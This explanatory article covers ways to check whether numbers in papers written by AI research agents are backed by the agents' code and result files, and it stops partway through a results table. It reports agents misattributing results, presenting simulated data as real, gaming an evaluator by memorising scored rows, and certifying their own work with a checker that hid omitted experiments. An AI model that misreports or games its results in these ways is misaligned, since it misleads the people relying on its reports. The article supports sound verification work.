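# Verifying AI-generated numerical results by auditing the code that produced them

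## What has to be true for a reported number to be backed by code?

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps and then reports what it found. Given a research question and a computer, a current agent can download data, train models, run an experiment dozens of times and write it all up as a paper with tables. Most readers see only the paper, where a number that a program computed looks the same as one that the language model wrote down without computing it. Auditing the code means finding the files that the agent left and checking whether the number follows from them.

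People had this worry about human authors before they had it about AI. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) quotes a 1990s remark by Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of open research code, that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship" and that the scholarship itself is the software and instructions that generated the figures.

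### From the data to the sentence

After a research task, an agent leaves behind a directory of files, or artifacts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 results failed an integrity check. They define a submission as a paper, its code and the execution logs. They also ask for records that a human researcher might never write down, such as a plan file timestamped before the evaluation runs, a training log for every random seed, and an account of the work attempted. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, later traced individual numbers through those submissions. The directories also held configuration files, machine-written result files and the source text of the paper. Agents often insert a number into that text through a macro, a placeholder that the typesetting program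 replaces with a stored value.

An invented example shows how a number passes through such files. An agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes. The test set has 1,000 items, half in each class, so guessing would get about 50% right. The agent trains the classifier five times, each time with a different seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The finished report contains the line "84.2% accuracy, mean of five seeds".

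Producing that line starts with a data file that holds the items and their correct labels. A training script reads the data and a configuration file, which sets the seed, and trains a classifier. The classifier labels each test item, and another script, the evaluator, counts how many of those labels match the correct ones. For one seed it counts 842 out of 1,000 and writes 84.2 into a results file. This is one run, meaning one execution of given code on given data with given settings. The five runs scored 81.4, 82.0, 82.3, 83.1 and 84.2, which gives a mean of 82.6 and a standard deviation of 1.08.

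The line in the report is wrong because it gives the best seed's score as the mean. This overstates the gain over the baseline (the simpler method that the agent compares against), which scored 81.0 in its only run. The reported gain is 3.2 points, but the five runs support a gain of 1.6.

Every file in the example is correct, though. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) separates the outcome of a machine-learning experiment (here, the 1,000 labels) from the analysis (the accuracy) and the interpretation (the classifier beats the baseline). The outcomes and the analysis of each run are correct, but an error entered between the results files and the prose, where no program was checking. The number's provenance, which is the recorded chain from a reported number back to the run, code and data that produced it, would expose the error.

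### Four questions about one number

"Is this number backed by code?" can mean at least four things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. Presence: does the value appear anywhere in the agent's files?
2. Provenance: does it come from the run, and the quantity, that the report names?
3. Re-execution: does the submitted code give the number again?
4. Validity: does the code measure the thing that the report is about?

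It is easy to check whether a reported number appears in an agent's files, but finding it there says very little about whether the code backs the reported result. The classifier's 84.2 passes this check because it is in a results file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting. Another paper reported that a method increases the number of gates in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was the time, in seconds, that one step of a program took. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so a short one will often appear somewhere by chance.

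A reported number can also be a real score taken from the wrong experiment. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers by five research agents. In a paper on placing language models across processors, one of the agents, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, reported a score of 25.39, but the solution it submitted scored 22.79. The auditors found the 25.39 in the summary of an ablation, a side experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. The language model that wrote the paper had received summaries from every stage and took the score from the wrong one. The same fault appeared in three more of that agent's papers. In one of them, the misplaced score was lower than the correct one, so a bias toward better results can't fully explain the fault.

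A number can have valid provenance and still fail re-execution. For the same processor task, a different paper by the same agent relied on a score of 26.26, but Meng and colleagues got 22.34 when they ran the submitted code. The code included a loop that tuned its parameters, but the loop ran only if a setting in the computing environment turned it on. That setting was different in the auditors' environment, so the code used its default parameters. The code had produced the higher score, but someone with only the submitted files could not reproduce it without knowing about the setting.

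Code can also give the same number every time but measure the wrong thing. One agent in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the script that launches the runs, and then built a completion checker from that script's list. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and rerunning it will give the same result. The agent relied on this figure as a measure of agreement with the plan, but it measures agreement with the launch script. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 code repositories made by agents. The code reproduced the reported metrics in 33 of them, but only 25 of those 33 were also free of mismatches between paper and code, leaked test data and similar faults.

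The order from weak to strong is not strict, however, because a correct number can fail the presence check. Suppose the agent in the classifier example had averaged the five scores correctly while writing but never saved the average. Then 82.6 would appear in no file, and a search for the reported value would reject the right number and accept the wrong one. In one agent's submissions, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found values that the agent had computed while writing and that no file contained.

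### How the chain breaks

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes such faults as breaks in the chain between a claim and its evidence. For numbers, it helps to distinguish five kinds of break because they need different checks.

A fabricated number is one presented as a result that no computation produced. Fabrication is the first accusation people make, but the files alone rarely prove it. In a labelled sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found six numbers without any source but did not call any of them fabricated, since an agent may compute a value and not save it. A number can also be fabricated without any intent to deceive. In a case from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that audit other agents, a report gave the rate of confusion between two rare classes as 34%, but the notebook output was 43%. If nothing else in the files yields 34%, the number counts as fabricated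 even if the cause was a copying error.

Fabrication is harder to spot when it happens inside the code, as when a result is hard-coded, or typed into the script as a constant. A script that only prints 84.2 will put 84.2 in the log of the named run and print it again on every re-execution. The number passes the presence, provenance and re-execution checks even though the script measures nothing. To catch this, an auditor has to read the code, or change the data and notice that the number doesn't change.

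A misattributed number exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric, run or statistic. The classifier's 84.2 is one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar case from a real paper, which reported a single seed's value as the average over three. Other papers in their sample reported a standard deviation of 0.0453 as an error of 0.045 and attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to the proposed method. Misattributed numbers were much more common in the sample than numbers with no source.

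A reported number can be out of date even if it was correct when it was first computed. For example, an agent might discover that some test items were also in the training data, remove them, and rerun everything, but leave the old accuracy in the abstract. The old results file is probably still in the directory and looks just like the new one. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgment in agents, warns its auditors that the submitted files may include logs and results from earlier runs, which do not count as results of the evaluation.

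Selection is a harder problem, because the reported sentence can be entirely true. If the report had said "84.2% accuracy, seed 5", the number would be traceable and the code would reproduce it. But a reader who doesn't know about the other four seeds will expect about 84% from the next run, when the average so far is 82.6%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do research on their own, lists results picked afterwards from many attempts as one of the things a finished manuscript may rest on. The report leaves out how many attempts there were, and if the agent deleted the others, the remaining files may not contain that information either.

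Finally, the code can be wrong. The National Academies point out in a footnote that a second researcher who runs the same mistaken code will get results that are "consistent but still incorrect". With agents, the mistake is sometimes an exploit. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment on recordings of Quran recitation, one agent lowered its measured error by any means available, including memorising the rows on which the evaluator scored it. The error was measured accurately, but it didn't measure what it was supposed to. Sometimes the code is right and the author misreads its output. Meng and colleagues found a paper that treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the baseline's 1035.1, the worst result, came out as the best.

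These kinds overlap. If the agent in the classifier example mixed up two fields while writing, its 84.2 is misattributed. If it looked for the best seed, the number is also selected. The results files would be the same in both cases.

### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

People asked to check a result may do three different things. They can rerun the original code on the original data, write new code from the paper's description and run it on the original data, or collect new data and see whether the finding holds.

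The terms for these have conflicting definitions, as Gundersen found in a survey of those in use. The National Academies, as quoted in Library Carpentry's *Overview of Scientific Reproducibility*, use "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. New code on old data fits neither definition well. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) calls it "data reproducibility". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, distinguishes the two terms by whether the second team used the original team's artifacts or built everything afresh. ACM also swapped the two terms in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means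 what "Results Reproduced" means now.

For the classifier, re-execution means running the five seeds again. If the scores are the same as before, their mean is 82.6 and the report is wrong. Writing a new classifier from the paper's method section tests whether that section describes what the code did. Labelling 1,000 fresh items tests whether the classifier performs well outside this test set. Only re-execution directly tests whether code backs the reported number, because a new study could get 84% by luck even if the original report was wrong, or 75% even if it was accurate.

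An auditor needs to rerun the code that the agent left, without running the agent again. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent for open problems, notes that a new session will produce different proposals because the model's output varies from run to run. Anyone can still recheck the published results, because the agent's developers released each solution with the program that verifies it.

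### What agents change

Human authors commit all of these faults too, but agents write fast and checking is slow. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system wrote papers for about $15 each and that another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. William Jacoby, a political scientist, told the National Academies that one journal's standing arrangement for rerunning the computations in its articles took about eight hours per article. At that rate, checking the 100 papers would take about 800 hours. Even a single project can generate a log that nobody reads from end to end. *Transect* (2026), which covers tools for reading agents' logs, describes long runs as lasting days or weeks, with thousands of actions and sometimes hundreds of subordinate agents.

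Good prose used to be weak evidence of care, and it is even weaker now. Meng and colleagues put their 75 papers through an automated reviewer, and the five agents' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4 for clarity, but from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness.

Readers also can't rely on an AI agent to explain its numbers afterward. A human analyst who wrote "mean of five seeds" can go back to the spreadsheet and explain the figure. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, an agent's report is often read by people who never see the code or logs. They can ask the model, but a new session has no record of the run beyond the files, and its answer is also generated text that needs checking.

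An agent's results are easier to check in one respect, because the agent works inside a directory that someone can keep, whereas a journal article usually arrives without the outputs of the runs behind it. This helps only if someone does keep the directory and publish it. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reader of the classifier report could train the program and get an accuracy in the low eighties, but could not tell which of the original runs, if any, had scored 84.2.

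## How often do AI agents report numbers their own files do not support?

The rate depends on whether one counts papers or numbers. Lee and colleagues published the directories their agents left behind, and 84% of the papers had failed an integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the results behind individual numbers in those papers and found support for most of the numbers. Both findings can be true because one bad number is enough to fail a paper.

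### One failed criterion fails the paper

Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the 15 problems. Each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification with the grading conditions. One condition was that every number in the agent's own paper must trace to a log entry, so the agents knew about this check in advance. They had no time limit, and when an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review and improve its submission, for up to five rounds.

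Lee and colleagues graded the submissions with a language model, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine agents. It checked each submission against about 18 integrity criteria, such as whether the method described in the paper matches the code. It graded each submission four times, and a submission had to pass each criterion in at least three of the four gradings.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. Eleven came from GPT-6 Astra, six from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) made 15 attempts each, and none passed.

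This rule is strict. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 18 criteria would pass all of them only 40% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more of the criteria than GPT-5.6 Sol (90% against 89%) but had fewer clean papers. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which passes a submission that meets at least 90% of its criteria. Under that rule, Astra passes 13 of 15, and Sol and Opus 5.5 pass nine each, but the other six agents still pass none. Those six met only 54% to 67% of the criteria, so the strictness of the first rule doesn't explain their result.

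Astra graded its own papers, which could have biased the results in its favor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran a second judge, built on an Anthropic model, on 30 of the submissions. It too found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, although it passed twice as many papers overall. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of the companies' agents more strongly than the exact failure rate.

The papers that passed also came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 hours for the failures. This association disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent did the work, because the slower agents tended to be the ones that failed.

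### What the papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the faults in the 114 failed submissions into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent had not done. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the judge's verdicts one criterion at a time. Of 2,376 checks, 469 failed, and the failures were very uneven:

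| What the criterion tests | Share of checks that failed |
|---|---|
| Paper and code agree | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| Paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Agent followed the method stated beforehand | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| Baseline is reported honestly | 8% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No hard-coded values | 1% |

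The judge's explanations show that many of these faults are ordinary. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a physical-model term that the final simulation never applied. In each case, the agent had done something close to what the paper described.

The 5% in the bottom rows is better read as a minimum rate of cherry-picking, because a judge can only flag selection that left evidence.

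The most common fault was a mismatch between paper and code, and its frequency also varied widely among agents. Astra never failed a check for it, Sol failed 16% of the time, Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the others failed between 56% and 84%. The agents had up to five rounds to review their work, so Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why they hadn't caught more of these mismatches. In 58 runs, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it.

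### Numbers checked by hand

A failed criterion shows that something is wrong with a paper's numbers but not where the bad ones came from. The judge also checked few numbers, since submissions averaged only about 2.4 criteria on number traceability. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore hand-labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 submissions. The annotator saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files. A number counted as traceable only if a result entry gave that value for the same quantity, experiment and model.

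Forty-five of the 256 were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 results, 158 were traceable and 53 were not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and the annotator found no source for the other six.

These raw counts need adjusting because the researchers deliberately oversampled numbers that their automatic checker had already matched to a source. After reweighting, misattributed numbers make up 81% of the unsupported ones, down from 89%. In the part of the first sample reserved for testing, about 77% of all reported results have support, also after reweighting, compared with about 69% in a second, later sample. So between a fifth and a third of the decimal results in these papers lacked the right source.

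The misattributed numbers fall into a few patterns. The table gives an example of each and shows which one the constructed classifier report fits.

| Pattern | Number in the paper | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
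| Wrong aggregation | Mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
| Wrong aggregation (classifier example) | 84.2%, mean of five seeds | The best seed's accuracy; the mean is 82.6% |
| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control using raw input | An error of 0.1437 for a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | Gate count multiplied by 1.57 | A timer line: one step took 1.57 seconds |
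| Setting reported as a result | Encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

Most of these errors look like mix-ups between neighbouring entries. An agent that reads a results file with fields for the mean, the standard deviation and each seed can easily copy the wrong value.

The timer line is harder to explain as a mix-up, because an agent looking for a gate count would not naturally copy the duration of a step. It seems more likely that the 1.57 matched the timer by chance. The agent may have calculated it without saving the calculation, or made it up. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered reported values by adding seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often be labeled "wrong source", because the label records where else a value occurs, not how the agent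 arrived at it. The researchers say a few of the matches were with unrelated lines, so mix-ups probably do account for most of the 47, but the 81% does not measure how often agents avoid making numbers up.

Some of the six numbers without a source are quoted from earlier literature, and others may be values that the agent never saved, so the lack of a source does not prove that the agent invented them.

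The sample is small and comes from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences. Both annotators belonged to the research team, although they labelled 48 of the numbers independently and agreed on 45. When the first annotator later relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so the original count of misattributed numbers may be too low. The second sample contains nothing from Astra, the agent with the best integrity record.

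The researchers left a bigger gap by excluding whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years. This makes matching more manageable, but a claim of "ten seeds" for an experiment that used nine could never enter the sample, so the hand labels don't measure how often agents get such counts wrong.

### Did the agents make the numbers up?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to calling failures like these fabrication, as commentators often do, because inventing results and attaching real results to the wrong experiment have different remedies. If agents invent results, users need to detect the inventions and distrust the agents. A program that copies values from result files into the paper would prevent much of the damage from attaching real results to the wrong experiment.

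*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of fabrication, reporting fabricated or invalidated experimental results in 80% of cases. That figure covers only ten of the benchmark's 201 machine-learning research tasks, all carried out by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, an LLM judge with access to the code and logs found that the reported results were based on synthesised or placeholder data.

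The logs show that the agent generated simulated results after it tried to run an experiment and hit an error or a missing software package, even when it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate. Human reviewers who mainly read the papers caught some cases from the numbers alone, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have been about 0.5. The judge found more cases because it could see the code.

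Chen and colleagues looked separately for "faked experimental results", which they define as data, metrics or outcomes that are fabricated or come from experiments nobody performed. Each of two research agents produced such results in more than half of ten tasks. Human annotators confirmed these findings, but they reviewed only evidence that the LLM judges had already flagged. They could therefore reject false alarms but were unlikely to find cases the judges had missed.

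Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the predecessor of the AI Scientist-v2, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five of the system's twelve experiments never ran. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained what the evaluators call "incorrect or hallucinated numerical results". This category covers errors in both hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and performance metrics, and it doesn't distinguish miscopied numbers from invented ones.

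In the case that Beel and colleagues describe in most detail, the program computed the result rather than making it up, but the result could not support the comparison in the paper. The AI Scientist was testing e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. It was supposed to try two, three, four and five splits but used two throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and the energy-saving method came out as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. Their evaluation used one dataset and one experimental template, so the four out of seven is a weak basis for a general rate.

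The four studies count different things:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Failures | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Paper fails at least one integrity criterion | 114 of 135 papers | LLM judge |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Value is absent from the files or belongs to something else | 53 of 211 numbers, before reweighting | Human annotators |
| Chen and colleagues | Results rest on synthesised or placeholder data | 8 of 10 tasks | LLM judge |
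| Beel and colleagues | Numerical results are incorrect or hallucinated, wrong settings included | 4 of 7 papers | The evaluators |

These definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same number. Suppose the agent in the classifier example could not download its data, so it wrote a script to generate 1,000 artificial items, trained on similar ones with five seeds, and correctly reported the mean. An annotator who compared the report with the results file would find that mean under the right name and call it traceable. A judge who read the code would find synthesised data and report a fabricated result. Strictly, the number isn't fabricated, because a computation produced it, but it fails on validity.

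For this reason, the 80% from Chen and colleagues doesn't mean that agents typed in 80% of their results without computing them, and the hand labels of Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't rule out simulated data. In the 2026 benchmark, simulated data presented as real would probably be classed as a mismatch between paper and code, the most common fault. The published categories don't show how many of those 90 submissions had this problem and how many had a milder one, such as the wrong number of epochs.

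The models had also changed a great deal between the studies. Simulated results may have become rarer since early 2025, because newer agents are better at getting experiments to run and so have fewer missing results to replace. However, none of these studies applied the same check to both generations. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65.3% of the integrity criteria, Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%.

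## How can a number be traced to its source after the report is written?

Hand-labelling is too slow to use on every paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers, but the 99 agent-written papers they later checked with a program contained 14,577. Programs for checking reported numbers existed well before research agents, but the early ones used only the paper's text because human authors seldom published the output files of their runs.

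### Checks that need only the report

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. The p-value follows from the other two, so a program can recompute it and compare it with the reported one. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) did this for more than 250,000 p-values with a program called statcheck. Half of the papers that used such tests contained at least one p-value that didn't fit its statistic. In one paper in eight, the mismatch may have changed the conclusion.

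The comparison has to allow for rounding. A test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

statcheck reads only results written in the American Psychological Association's format, and it misses most results in tables. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual search of 49 articles, it had read 67.5% of the results. The program also has critics, as the title of one preprint makes plain: *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024).

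The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only a mean and a sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) explains it with an invented study in which 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

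Brown and Heathers applied the test to 71 psychology articles with suitable data, and 36 contained at least one mean that failed. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine sets, and confirmed a reporting error in all nine. Without the data, the test shows that something is wrong but not what the mean should have been.

An accuracy is also a mean, counting each correct label as one and each wrong label as zero. On the classifier's 1,000 test items, 842 correct labels give 84.2% and 843 give 84.3%, so a single run cannot score 84.25%. Averaging five runs gives a total out of 5,000, so the mean can be 84.24% or 84.26%, but still not 84.25%.

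The figure in the report, 84.2%, passes the GRIM test. GRIM can catch an error in a one-decimal percentage only if the sample is smaller than 1,000, because with 1,000 items every one-decimal percentage is possible. Among 847 people, for instance, 29.1% is impossible, since 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

Machine-learning papers often report several scores for the same test, so a checker can test whether the scores are consistent with each other. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a program that does this. Given how many positive and negative items are in the test set, it searches for numbers of correctly labelled positives and negatives that would produce all the reported scores, within rounding.

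In an example from *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023), a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. An accuracy of 0.8464 is consistent with the example's other two scores, but 0.8474 is not. Earlier versions of the method exposed a flaw in how more than 100 papers on blood vessels in retinal images had evaluated their programs. The classifier report gives only one score, but if it had given 86.0% accuracy on one class and 82.0% on the other, its overall accuracy would have to be 84.0%, because the classes are the same size.

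Failing such a test proves that either a score or the description of the experiment is wrong, but passing proves much less. The classifier's 84.2 is a real accuracy on the right test set, so arithmetic on that number alone cannot show that it comes from a single seed. A reader could have caught the error if the report had also given the best seed's score, because a mean equals the maximum only when all the seeds score the same. A language model that invents a table can also invent numbers that are consistent with each other. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated tables, points out that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers containing such tables.

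Language models that review the paper can catch a wider range of errors, but they also have only the text to work from. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The classifier report similarly omits the other four scores. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the result doesn't show how often an error reported by these systems is real.

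### From the sentence to the results file

A program with access to the agent's directory can look up the result that a sentence describes. Finding a matching value is not enough, since most of the unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled sample appeared somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around a reported number with the labels on each matching value. It uses no language model and always gives the same verdicts on the same files. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) had proposed that agents write special records for this purpose, but the checker works on the files that agents already leave.

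The method starts with the paper's source text. It replaces macros with their stored values, removes the bibliography, and extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters of prose or, for a table cell, with the row label, column header and caption. It skips numbers with only one significant digit because they would match too many unrelated values.

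Next, the checker indexes the numbers in machine-written result files, such as JSON, CSV and log files. Each entry also has a context, which is the file path and the labels that lead to the value, or the whole line in a log. The index leaves out code, the agent's notes and the paper itself, because a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. An early version indexed rendered copies of the paper by mistake, so a reported number could count as evidence for itself. The checker also sets aside bulk data, such as CSV files with more than 200 rows, because summary statistics rarely come from those files.

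A reported number matches an entry if the entry rounds to it at the reported precision. For example, 0.8749 matches 0.87487, and 8.04% matches 0.0804. The checker then scores each match. If C is the set of content words around the reported number and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share. The denominator grows with the number of different words across the two sets, so an entry doesn't score well just because its label is long and generic. Suppose the number has nine context words, the entry has six, and they share four. Together they have 9 + 6 − 4 = 11 different words, so the score is 4 / (√11 · √9), or about 0.40. The reported number keeps the highest score among its matches.

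A wrong number can also score well if the files are full of similar values with similar labels. To test for this, the checker repeats the scoring with decoys, which are copies of the number with a slightly different value and the same context. It shifts the value by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last decimal place in each direction. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker then computes a p-value from the rank of the real number among them:

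p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, the lowest possible p is 1/11, or about 0.09, and this happens only if the reported number outscores every decoy. A single tie raises p to 2/11, or about 0.18.

The checker has three verdicts. It certifies a number if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so a single tied decoy prevents certification. It calls a number untraced if no entry outside the bulk data matches. Every other number is unattributed, meaning the value occurs but the checker cannot tie it to the result in the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both cut-offs before they labelled any numbers.

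In one example, a paper reported an entropy that rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched this number. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number, consistent with the human label.

The best match for the encoder result of 0.1000 was the configuration setting, which scored 0.11, just 0.01 below the cut-off. The checker correctly left the number unattributed, as the human label for this match was "wrong source".

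### The classifier's 84.2

Suppose the agent in the classifier example saved each seed's accuracy in its own file. The entry for 84.2 has the words "results", "seed" and "accuracy". The agent also saved the correct mean, 82.6, in an entry with the words "results", "summary", "mean" and "accuracy".

The line "84.2% accuracy, mean of five seeds" has four context words: "accuracy", "mean", "five" and "seeds". It shares only "accuracy" with the entry for 84.2, because the comparison requires exact matches and so doesn't match "seed" with "seeds". The two sets contain six different words, so the score is 1 / (√6 · √4), or 0.20. The decoys run from 83.2 to 85.2, none matches another seed's score, and the checker certifies the wrong number.

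The outcome changes if the same line appears in a longer passage with ten more content words, none of which occur in the labels:

| Number in the report | Matching entry | Score in the short line | Score in the longer passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.2 | Fifth seed's accuracy | 0.20, certified | 0.07, unattributed |
| 82.6 | Saved mean | 0.41, certified | 0.13, certified |

The checker accepts the true mean and holds back the false one in the longer passage, but it accepts both in the short line. The formula counts shared words and weights them equally, so lacking "mean", the word that matters here, affects the entry for 84.2 no more than lacking any other word would.

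One of the decoys for 82.6 is 82.0, which matches the second seed's real score. That match scores lower than the saved mean, so 82.6 still passes.

### How often the verdicts are right

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the verdicts with their 211 hand-labelled results. Searching for the value alone accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The full checker certified 85 results, of which 78 had the right source (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the papers held out until the checker was finished, 27 of 29 certified results were right.

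The checker achieves this by leaving most numbers undecided. After reweighting, it found only about a third of the traceable results.

In tests of what each component contributes, ignoring bulk data made almost no difference to the labelled results. Adding the context score cut the number of accepted results from 206 to 103 and raised the share with the right source from 77% to 92%. The decoy test removed another 18, but 17 of those were traceable.

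By that measure, the decoy test does more harm than good, but it performs much better on values that are certain to be wrong. Among the values that the researchers had altered by seven units, the context score alone accepted 18.9%, and adding the decoy test reduced this to 1.3%. The labelled sample contains few numbers that an agent might have made up, so the decoy test can catch little there. Someone concerned only about mix-ups between real results could leave the test out and certify more numbers.

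The comparison includes two natural alternatives. One keeps the matching step but replaces shared words with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other is an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the annotators' written guide, the number's context and the three best-matching entries. The comparison covers 129 results not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable.

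| Method | Results accepted | Accepted and traceable | Share of traceable results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Sentence embeddings, no decoys | 21 | 20 | 21% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| LLM verifier | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and LLM verifier both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The 54% for the checker is higher than a third because these figures are not reweighted.

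Embeddings do poorly because they capture general meaning, whereas the labels in result files depend on exact fragments of text. For example, the three letters "std" distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

The LLM verifier found nearly every traceable result, but it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers among all the labelled results. The checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers of both kinds.

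The two methods work well together because they make different mistakes. In the comparison, the checker certified 57 results, of which six were wrong. The verifier rejected five of those six and accepted all 51 correct ones. Among the results that only the verifier accepted, 80% were traceable, which is too low for a final verdict but useful for deciding what a person should check first. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the verifier receives only the entries that the checker's matching step selects.

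### An uncertified number may still be right

In the held-out papers, the checker did not certify 31 results, of which 19 were traceable (57% after reweighting, compared with 72% in the earlier sample). At the held-out rates, the checker would certify about 23 of every 100 results. About 44 of the other 77 would have the right source, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would be wrong more than half the time.

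Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable results that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the correct entry scored higher than every decoy but fell just short of the cut-off. This typically happened when one sentence reported several numbers, because the words describing the other numbers reduced the overlap. In six cases, the decoys matched as well as the correct entry, which can happen in a dense grid of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored highest, often a log line or an entry with a generic label.

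These causes are unrelated to the report's honesty, and some penalise thorough work. For example, an agent that reports a fine grid of results produces more neighbouring values for the decoys to match. The researchers therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person instead of counting them against the author.

### Differences between agents

The researchers ran the checker on the whole benchmark and got usable results for 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others had result files too large to store or to process within the time limit.

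| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers | Certified | Value in no result file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
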